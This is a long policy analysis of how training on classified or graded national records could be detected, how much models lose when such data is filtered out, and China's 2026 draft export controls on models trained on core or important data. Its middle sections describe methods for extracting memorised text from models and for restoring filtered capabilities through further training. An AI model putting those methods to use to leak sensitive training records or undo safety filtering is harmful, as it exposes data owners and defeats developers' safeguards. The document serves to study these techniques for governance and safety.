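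The ten graded documents that the classifier missed stay in the corpus either way, and the developer may never notice them. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to suppress medical knowledge in small models, used one classifier both to select training data and to define some of its tests, and warns that the selection and the tests may share blind spots. Spot checks help little with data this rare. Only about one in 2,500 random samples of 4,000 documents, the size China's standards require for human checks, would contain a graded document.

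### Grades that depend on context

A classifier needs examples to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on more than 15,000 labelled papers on hazardous biology. A developer without access to graded data has no such collection, and may not know which subjects to look for if the catalogue is unpublished. A ministry could train the classifier itself and hand it over, but the developer could then run it on millions of documents and work out what the ministry considers sensitive.

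Even with examples, the wording of a document may not reveal its grade. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary and concepts, so keywords cannot separate them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds classifiers hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, though it still considers filtering safer than relying on safeguards added after training. Graded records can be even harder to separate, since an unpublished soil survey uses the same words as a published one.

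Filters that check one document at a time also cannot apply a grade based on volume. For medical records, the developer has to count patients across everything a supplier has sold it. It might also have to add up the counts from suppliers who are each below the limit.

Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, trained algorithms on nearly a million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, using the text along with details such as the sender and subject. The algorithms identified 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives. Official secrecy is therefore fairly predictable, at least in good conditions like these, where officials had already labelled every document.

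The algorithms could, however, miss an innocuous-looking classified travel booking because nothing in it showed that the traveller was on a sensitive mission. They also had trouble with "limited official use", a label with no clear definition, which suggests that classifiers may have similar trouble with the catch-all clauses in Chinese lists. Some apparent errors were mistakes by officials, who had mislabelled hundreds of the cables that the algorithms identified as classified. Such inconsistent decisions limit the accuracy of any classifier trained on them.

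The U.S. Department of State (2024) later trained models on reviewers' past decisions about declassifying cables from 1995 to 1997. When people rechecked cables that the software had cleared, they agreed with 99.5% of its decisions, according to figures published by the National Academies. That figure is less impressive because 98% of all the cables were cleared in the end, so releasing everything would have been right about 98% of the time. The software settled 80% of the cables and cleared practically all of those, so people made nearly all the decisions to keep a cable secret.

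### Testing a finished model for a record

An inspector who suspects that a developer trained a model on a graded record can test the model for signs of it, a method called membership inference. A language model gives each successive word of a text a probability, and the probabilities tend to be slightly higher for texts in its training corpus. An inspector with the weights can calculate these probabilities. Some interfaces also provide them, but most of these tests do not work through an interface that returns only finished answers. Testing through an interface also means sending the graded record to the developer, which may itself be an export if the developer is abroad.

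Researchers often measure such tests by the probability that a test ranks a random training document above a random unseen one. This score, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that the tests hardly worked. They tried five methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and nearly all the scores were below 0.6. One reason was that developers train on enormous corpora and typically use each document only about once. Another was that unseen texts overlap with the training data, which contained almost a third of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles. Earlier studies had reported better results, but Duan and colleagues attribute these to comparing old training documents with newer unseen ones, which a test can tell apart by subject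 matter.

A stronger method already existed for smaller models. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that compares the suspect model with reference models the tester trains. If a record is much more predictable to the suspect model than to reference models trained without it, the record was probably in the corpus.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to try this on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack clearly beat guessing, but under normal training conditions its best score was 0.699, and its score on the largest model was only 0.553. Repetition made the attack much more successful, raising the score from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model was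 trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. Few inspectors could afford this attack on a frontier model. *CheckMIABench* (2026) left the method out of its comparison because of the cost, and found that none of the existing attacks it tested had statistically significant success.

Larger models have not made detection easy either. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 attacks on open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The best average score was 0.68, and scores for pre-training data were around 0.6. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off.

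### One record or a whole archive

An average score of 0.7 is little help in deciding whether an inspector can accuse anyone. Carlini and colleagues argue that a test should be judged by how many training records it finds while raising very few false alarms. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured this in an unusually well-controlled experiment.

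Researchers reran the last 50 billion tokens (roughly, word fragments) of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, after inserting one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They then compared their model with the original, which had trained on the same data apart from the replacements. A real inspector would not have such a closely matched model for comparison. For documents inserted once, the score was 0.767, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If two in every 1,000 documents tested came from the training data, more than 99% of accusations at that threshold would be false.

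The detection rate depends on the kind of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of scientific papers. It detected about 79% of papers that appeared eight times, although that estimate is based on roughly 100 pairs.

Whole collections are much easier to detect, because many weak signals add up. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The researchers needed 87 pairs when they had only an earlier published version of the model for comparison.

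This suits data that is graded for its volume, because an inspector doesn't need to prove anything about a single scan. A hospital could choose a random portion of its archive, never share it, and later give it to the inspector as a set of unseen records. These must be very similar to the records the hospital did share. In the experiment, scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted also became more predictable because the model had trained on other papers, and this effect was larger than that of inserting a particular paper. The experiment used text, so the same numbers may not hold for brain scans.

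The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) finds these tests markedly more effective on fine-tuned models than on pre-training data. This should help an inspector, since a developer is quite likely to use a specialised archive for fine-tuning.

### Evidence that would persuade a court

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an inspector can't calculate the risk of a false accusation. That would require knowing how the same model would have behaved without the disputed data, and nobody can repeatedly retrain a large commercial model to find out. Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the hero's name than to a rejected alternative, because the internet is full of fan sites and reviews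 that use it.

The objection is strong for public texts but weaker for a closed archive, which fan sites don't quote, provided the hospital chose its withheld records at random.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that the data's owner pick a random code, called a canary, from a large set of possible codes and hide it in the data in advance. After training, the inspector ranks all the possible codes by the probability the model assigns them. If the model was never trained on the data, the real code is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking, so the probability that it ranks among the top *k* of *N* codes is at most *k*/*N*. With a million possible codes, it would rank in the top ten by chance at most once in 100,000 cases.

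A ministry could require holders of important data to put a different code in every copy they sell, which might also reveal which buyer passed the data on. Holders would have to add the codes before releasing the data, and a developer's cleaning software might remove them. A code that appeared only once in the training data might leave too faint a trace in the model to detect.

Another option is to get the model to reproduce the data. If it produces a long passage that matches a graded document word for word, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the text, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a match by chance. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) shows that researchers could reconstruct a heavily memorised book from a model's weights, starting from one short passage. *Extracting books from production language models*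 (2026) covers four commercial models and fourteen books. The researchers often recovered nearly exact text from part of the first chapter before the output diverged from the book.

Famous books are easier to extract from a model because many copies and quotations circulate online. A graded record may appear in a corpus only once, so an inspector who fails to extract it has learned very little. Even extracting it doesn't show where the developer got the text. The developer may have bought the archive illegally or scraped a page that someone else had leaked.

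### What a cooperative developer can show

A developer that cooperates can open its records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends logging the source of each part of the corpus, the restrictions on it, the filtering rules, the dataset versions used in training and any exceptions that managers approved.

Many developers would struggle to produce such a log, because the origins of most large corpora are thinly documented, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The same work describes a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that required the AI company to destroy the pirated datasets and certify that it had not trained any deployed model on them. Such a certificate makes lying riskier, but its accuracy depends on the company's own records.

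Cryptography can make those records harder to change later. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and altering one character of the file produces a completely different code. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that tie the hashes of training datasets to one particular model file. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), the training platform records the hashes during the run, so nobody has to trust the developer to report them. A ministry could compare these hashes with those of graded files without seeing the rest of the corpus. The comparison would find only exact copies, so a developer could avoid a match by cropping each scan slightly.

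A signed list can also leave out a dataset. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore propose a way to check whether the declared data really produced the weights:

1. The developer calculates a random seed from the hashes of all its training data. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so changing even one record afterwards would change both.
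2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
3. The inspector receives the data, code and checkpoints. A model briefly fits the data it has just processed unusually well, so the inspector can test whether each checkpoint matches the data that supposedly came before it.
4. The inspector repeats a few suspicious stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

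The researchers tried this on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and on other models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their new tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated training. The tests detected checkpoints that the researchers had invented and a false training history that they had combined from two runs.

Undeclared data is harder to find because the inspector can't test for records without knowing about them. Choi and colleagues repeated a stretch of training and detected extra computer code equal to 5% of the data in that stretch. But they acknowledge that a developer could escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to a few stretches. The code they added was about 0.3% of the data in the whole training run. The 1,000 graded documents in a corpus of 10 billion would make up a share nearly 30,000 times smaller.

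The method is also poorly suited to current training practice. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because the training data doesn't exist in advance. Beam's developer used reinforcement learning and then distilled two teacher models into one, so an inspector would also need the history of both teachers. The developer would have to trust the inspector with its data, code and weights, and the inspector would need hardware capable of repeating parts of the run.

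Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need for trust by letting a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then query the hidden data, and might be able to check whether it contains any record on a ministry's list.

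This still takes far too much computation for large language models, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method needs less computation and proves how well a finished model predicts a set of test sequences, without checking how the developer trained it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations it covered took 131 seconds. An auditor might be able to use such a proof to run a membership test on secret weights, but the proof would not show what was in the corpus.

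## What a model loses when data is withheld

Even if a regulator could find every graded record in a corpus, removing those records would limit the model only if the developer had wanted them in the first place and the model had no other way to learn what they contain. Both conditions depend heavily on what the model is for.

### What general-purpose models learn from

Frontier developers publish few details of their corpora. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* filtering study, calls the big AI companies "incredibly secretive" about pre-training. She blames competition and copyright risk. The main ingredients are well known, though:

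- public web pages, often from large crawls such as Common Crawl
- computer code, much of it from public repositories
- licensed text, such as books and news archives
- synthetic data, which other models write or rewrite
- practice tasks, such as programming problems with automatic tests, from which a model learns by trial and error

National grades probably cover very little of a frontier model's training data. China's lists mostly concern unpublished records, so a public web page is unlikely to have a grade unless somebody leaked its contents. Licensed books raise copyright questions instead. A programming exercise usually describes no real company or place. Synthetic data can be an exception, since China's car-data guidelines also cover material generated from street video.

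A Chinese chatbot company's own chat logs may be the part of its corpus most likely to be graded, because a popular chatbot can easily have enough users to pass the 10 million threshold used in Beijing's free trade zone.

Developers may also become less selective about the web. Most of them filter web text for quality, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments in which using no filter worked best when text was scarce and computing power plentiful. If that holds for frontier models, a leaked spreadsheet that a quality filter would once have removed is more likely to reach training, although it would still be one page among billions.

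Different kinds of data can also partly replace each other. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes pre-training on text and images together, followed by practice tasks in both. Practice on the visual tasks also improved the model's scores on text-based tests of knowledge and reasoning. This makes it hard to predict what a model will lack from a list of the datasets it never saw.

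### Fields that depend on closed records

Driving is the opposite case. Carmakers hold most of the recordings that a good driving model needs, and in China nearly any useful collection is large enough to be classified as "important data".

Most of the data needed to train robots doesn't exist yet. ChinaTechNews' *China’s data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, that robots need about 10 million hours of real training data, while only 100,000 to 1 million hours of high-quality data exist worldwide. A classification grade that kept 10,000 hours of factory recordings out of training would remove 1% to 10% of the world's high-quality data, whereas removing 10,000 web pages from a chatbot's corpus would make no noticeable difference.

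Data classification isn't the cause of the shortage of robot training data. China is trying to increase the supply with more than 70 training grounds for robots, about 86% of which focus on manufacturing, and 46 more are on the way. The National Data Administration also plans to write standards for the data. As the recordings accumulate, officials may have to decide whether detailed footage of a battery production line counts as "important data".

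Some health archives already restrict training directly. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the American research programme All of Us lets approved researchers analyse its health records and build models on its own cloud platform. They can't take those models away or use the records to train outside models, because the programme fears losing control of the data. This rule restricts training far more than China's duties for important data do, though it isn't based on a national grade.

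Such a rule has the most effect late in training. The National Academies point out that developers build the most competitive specialist models by adapting a model trained on general data to a particular field. A developer without hospital records can still build a chatbot trained on medical textbooks and journals, but would struggle to match Neuro-VL, the Michigan brain-imaging model.

In biology, new capabilities have often followed new datasets. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, learned from about 200,000 structures that biologists had determined experimentally and deposited in a public database over decades. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the Academies' report, explains that few other biological datasets are as large and consistent. Models lacked some of the capabilities that worry biosecurity experts largely because nobody had collected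 the necessary training data.

### Language models trained without hazardous text

The best evidence on withholding data comes from AI safety research. Researchers train similar models with and without hazardous text, then compare what the models can do.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document their keyword list flagged, about one in twelve. They repeated some of the remaining text so this model trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

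The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Such tests can be misleading, because someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

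Anthropic's filtering had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They drew replacements from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered corpora had the same number of documents. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores for general knowledge, ordinary science, prose and code did not fall significantly.

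The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so filtering had little room to lower its score. Chen and colleagues could have removed more text by lowering the classifier's threshold, but a filter that removed too much mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. An article about water-saving farms, for example, may contain one sentence about food poisoning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the strictest version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and left the rest of the document in place.

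The largest model trained with medical tokens filtered out predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria when asked about them. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

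The filtered models could still recognise medical questions, and after token filtering they learned to refuse them without refusing other questions. They were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer that withholds an entire field can therefore teach the model to refuse questions about it, but may find it hard to make the model refuse only the sensitive ones.

### Protein and genome models trained without viruses

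Biological data is easier to withhold selectively because databases usually record which organism each sequence came from. Developers have already withheld some of it from released models. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without viral sequences or certain tightly regulated pathogens. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, excluding viruses that can infect human cells. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this exclusion weakened its predictions about human viruses. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary on proposals to control biological data and tools, mentions a similar loss in ESM3.

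Without an otherwise identical model that was also trained on the viruses, it is hard to tell how much Evo 2 lost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for another family of models, ESM-2, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on a full corpus and on several reduced ones. The broadest cut removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the entries), and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%).

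In one test, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. When trained on the full corpus, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest on viral proteins. When viral proteins were left out of the corpus, the difference was only 0.071. For other proteins, it was about 0.23 in both cases. Larger models therefore lost more from the missing data, because they would have learned more from it. Rathi and Radford saw the same pattern with medicine.

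The narrow cut caused most of the damage. In models with 650 million parameters, the broad cut removed 42 times as many entries as the narrow one but increased the loss in predicting viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. When the researchers removed only some viral families, predictions worsened mainly for those families, so the remaining ones were poor substitutes. A small set of records can evidently matter a great deal if nothing else in the data resembles it.

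The National Academies had argued that nobody can tell in advance which data points lead to a risky prediction, so a developer would have to exclude large amounts of data and lose related benefits too. The narrow cut suggests that the excluded share can be small. The concern about lost benefits remains, because a model that predicts viral proteins poorly is also less useful to vaccine researchers.

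Maiwald and colleagues also restored nearly all the lost performance by training the models further on the withheld proteins. This took a small fraction of the original computing power, although larger models needed more. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had likewise found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training was not a durable safeguard by itself.

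### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Commercial developers also filter their training data. OpenAI, for example, has said that it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data for an open-weight model. But developers seldom publish the results of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the frontier developers that mentioned it gave precise details of what they had removed or how they judged whether it worked.

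Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was unusually open in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from training because anyone would be able to download the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

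| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. They also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, though someone who wants the missing skill can still download DeepSeek's model.

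*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains why the effect was so limited. Moonshot had taught hacking unintentionally, through security content in the general data used midway through training and security exercises among the practice tasks. The company removed both but kept ordinary programming, and a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has already learned much of what an attacker needs. K3.1 Pro also started from the same base as K3, so the cuts did not affect what K3 had learned about security in pre-training.

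K3's low score may be an accidental case of withholding. Michael Kratsios, the American science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's Claude models to improve K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have been weak at hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced questions about it, so Claude's answers would contain little on the subject. If this explanation is right, the gap lasted only one model generation, and Moonshot closed most of it without trying to.

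### Why some knowledge stays missing

Withholding data seems to work best for precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why their filter suppressed scientific knowledge, while attempts to prevent toxic behaviour by removing toxic text have had mixed results. Some models trained on the cleaned text were easier to trick. A model can learn to be rude from almost any kind of text, and it can learn general programming skill from too many sources for a developer to remove.

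Models can sometimes infer a fact that no document in the corpus states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports related experiments, including some in which models correctly described a behaviour after training only on examples of it. The Paris result is less alarming than it sounds, because the model had presumably already read a lot about Paris, and matching clues to a familiar place is easier than discovering an unknown one.

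A model can also learn some of the withheld material from a few traces left in its training data. The early language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge while using the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A developer that offers its model only through an interface could therefore keep sensitive records in a separate database that only trusted users can access. If the weights are published, anyone who has the records can give them to the model.

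How long the gap lasts after a model is published depends mainly on who can obtain the missing data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood more than ten times as much further training on hazardous text as models whose developers had added safeguards after training, but this was still not much training. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be harder to obtain than computing power. The question sets and documents they used in their tests had cost another team more than $200,000 to produce. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues' estimates exclude the cost of finding them.

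### Economic and geographic records

None of these experiments withheld the economic or geographic records that national schemes grade, so any conclusion about those records has to rest on analogy.

The analogy suggests that such gaps would last longer than those in the virus experiments, where anyone could download the missing data. Someone who wanted to add China's unpublished soil surveys to a model would have to obtain them first, and their grade is meant to make that difficult. Storage and export rules could therefore help keep knowledge out of models, even though the rules don't mention training.

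A grade, however, would usually remove much less than the filters did. O'Brien and colleagues removed most of the material on a subject, including papers that explained it, whereas a grade on soil surveys would leave every soil textbook in the corpus. A general-purpose model would still learn how soils form and what grows in them. It would lack the readings for particular fields, but it would probably have retained few of them anyway, because models learn little from a table that appears only once in training. A specialist model built to predict harvests would lose much more.

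Other data could fill the gap better when the missing facts follow a regular pattern. Soil acidity usually changes gradually across a landscape, so a model could estimate an unpublished reading from published ones nearby. The thickness of a particular bunker's roof follows no such pattern. The Paris experiment shows that models can combine geographic clues, while the protein experiments suggest that a model learns little about one family of viruses from data on another. The estimates below are educated guesses that apply this reasoning to four kinds of record that Chinese rules can grade.

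| Withheld record | Possible substitutes | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished soil survey | Published surveys, climate records, satellite images | Local detail, though rough estimates remain possible |
| A region's monthly freight figures | Ship tracking, company reports | Some accuracy, but old figures soon lose their value |
| One carmaker's street video | Other carmakers' video, simulation | Small if the developer can use the substitutes, large if it can't |
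| Design drawings of a nuclear power station | General engineering texts | Most details specific to that station |

For freight figures, what a model can look up matters more than what it trained on. A model trained in January can't have learned March's figures, but it can read them if a user supplies them or connects it to the right database.

Withholding data could also make it harder to protect the most sensitive places. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could recognise medicine as a whole but had trouble separating its branches. Similarly, a model that had never seen detailed harbour charts might learn to refuse all questions about harbours but not learn to single out those about naval harbours.

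A mapping agency could test much of this fairly cheaply by training two small models, one with its restricted survey and one without, and comparing how accurately they estimate values at places left out of both corpora. If the model without the survey did nearly as well, keeping the survey out of training would achieve little, although the agency might still have good reasons to keep the exact readings out of foreign hands.

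## When a model takes on the grade of its training data

China's data rules mostly apply to the records themselves and contain little about models trained on them. A draft that two Chinese ministries published on 16 October 2026 would extend the data's grade to the model, banning the export of large models trained on core data and requiring a licence for those trained on important data.

The draft amends a catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts for export. Companies can apply for a licence to export restricted technologies, but nobody may export prohibited ones. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology propose 40 additions, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The plan had been in preparation for months. In July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and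 Chip Technology* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about it.

### What the annex covers

The prohibited entry, as quoted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), covers large models that provide services after training on China's core data. The restricted entry has the same wording for important data, according to Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang. Large-model technology also needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

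- Training the model took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The data entries have no such minimum. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, explains that they apply however few parameters a model has. A small model trained on unpublished soil surveys would therefore need a licence.

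Rong names three models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but meets the ranking condition. Whether thresholds like these cover the right models is a separate question from what the models learned.

The wording of the data entries is open to dispute. A hospital's diagnostic model that only its own doctors use might not "provide services", and a small classifier for brain scans might not be a "large model", whatever the commentary suggests about size. The scope of the ban is also somewhat unclear. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) describes the banned item as the "core technologies" of models trained on sensitive national data, which could include training methods as well as weights.

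### Routes abroad

Whether a company is exporting technology depends on how foreigners access the model. In answers to reporters (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the main test was whether restricted technology moves out of China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise reports that the controls cover overseas deployment but not access through an interface.

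The table applies the ministry's answers to five routes. The column for core data is partly inference, because the spokesperson discussed only restricted models.

| How foreigners get the model | Restricted model | Model trained on core data |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to a server in China | No licence needed | Unclear, probably allowed |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | No licence needed | Unclear, probably banned |
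| Weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | Banned |
| Weights on a foreign customer's servers | Licence | Banned |
| First publication of the weights | Automatic licence | Banned |

There is a good argument that the exemption for interface access also covers prohibited models. When someone in Brazil sends a question to a server in Hangzhou, they receive an answer, but the weights stay in Hangzhou. If the test is whether technology leaves China, nothing has been exported. The spokesperson also used "restricted" loosely, since the test itself mentions only "restricted" technology and it would be absurd to conclude that prohibited technology can leave freely.

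However, the exemption also covers lightweight versions that run on the user's own device. Some form of the weights therefore does go abroad, so the exemption can't rest entirely on the idea that they stay in the country. It looks more like a concession for commercial uses that the ministry considers low-risk, and a concession for restricted models needn't extend to prohibited ones.

The difference probably matters most for phones and cars. A remote interface passes the ministry's test, but a phone version of a prohibited model fails it and would need an exemption, which nobody has offered. Even the remote interface carries some risk under data law. If a foreign user can get the model to repeat a core-data record, the developer has arguably sent that record abroad. A careful developer would ask the ministry before offering the model abroad, or not offer it abroad at all.

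China's draft would still let foreigners use a restricted Chinese model over the internet. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, asked Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from some of its most powerful models, though Chan reports that this restriction was later lifted.

### Open release

The draft's controls do not cover technology, such as an open model, that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. For technology that a company wants to release as open source, the ministry's spokesperson promised "automatic licences and other conveniences", which basically let the company export as soon as it files.

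Rong concludes that the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, will face no real restriction. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu can't use the exclusion for public technology.

For important data, this can make it easier to publish a model's weights than to install the model for one foreign customer. Suppose a developer has trained a model on restricted harbour surveys. It needs a licence to install the model on the servers of one bank in Malaysia, and may have to wait for a review, but it may need little more than a form to publish the weights for everyone, including the bank. If officials fear that the weights reveal something about the harbours, publication is the most dangerous route.

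The ministries probably designed this treatment for models that are restricted because they are large or highly ranked. China wants its companies to lead in open models, and the thresholds would otherwise slow many of their releases. Officials could still refuse automatic treatment to a model trained on important data, but the ministry's answers make no such exception.

A model trained on core data can't take this route, because no licence is available for prohibited technology. But the exclusion for public technology isn't limited to restricted entries. If someone leaked or unlawfully published such a model, other companies could argue that its technology was now in the public domain and pass copies on. The weights would then spread widely, even though the original publisher would be in serious trouble.

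### Registration before the rules are final

Part of the scheme already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a commerce ministry website before exporting any technology in the annex. The requirement also covers exports already under way on that date. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

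The form mainly covers the identities of the exporter and recipient, the technology's destination and purpose, and the value of the deal. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology do not list training data among the main items. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology falls within the annex, so an official learns that a model was trained on important data only if the developer recognised the data as important and chose to declare it.

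Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed their registrations and gone ahead with open-source release and overseas licensing. Six days is quick, and it supports the official claim that ordinary business can continue. But the account doesn't name the models or explain what the companies declared about their training data. The two cases show that registration doesn't have to delay a release, but not how officials would treat a model trained on important data.

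Comments closed on 15 November 2026. The announcement set no date for the final catalogue, and the duty to register lasts until the ministries bring that catalogue into force. The wait could be long, since the commerce ministry invited comments on an earlier revision in December 2022, closed them on 28 January 2023, and the ministries didn't finish the revision until December 2023. They had proposed seven new entries and adopted four, so the data entries may yet change or disappear.

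### The official case and its critics

The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country. Its spokesperson said the AI entries would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and gave the example of software that writes malicious code by itself. That example explains the entries on cyberattacks but does little to explain why a model's training data should make it need a licence.

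Other defenders have tried to explain the data rule. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the researcher Zhao Qiuyan praises the division between prohibited and restricted models as an "integration of regulation with end-use". That description fits the annex's rule on AI agents, which bans the export of high-performing agents built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure, but not the data rule, which depends on a model's training data regardless of its use. Yuyuan Tantian comes closer to explaining the data rule by saying that training on such data raises concerns about national data security.

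Rong sees the draft mainly as a response to Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent whose company moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the sale in April 2026. The duty to register a change to foreign control fits this account, and so does a State Council regulation on outbound investment that took effect in July. The regulation extends the technology catalogue to transfers made as part of an investment abroad, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. If the main aim was to keep valuable companies Chinese, the data entries may be a secondary precaution, which would help explain why people have said so little about them.

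Foreign analysts have commented mostly on the rivalry between countries. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Chan that access to technology was becoming more fragmented, as trade and investment already were. Two lawyers at the Dacheng firm who took part in the consultations were more favourable and said the ministries had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Yuyuan Tantian reports that their remaining concern was whether clearer operating instructions would follow.

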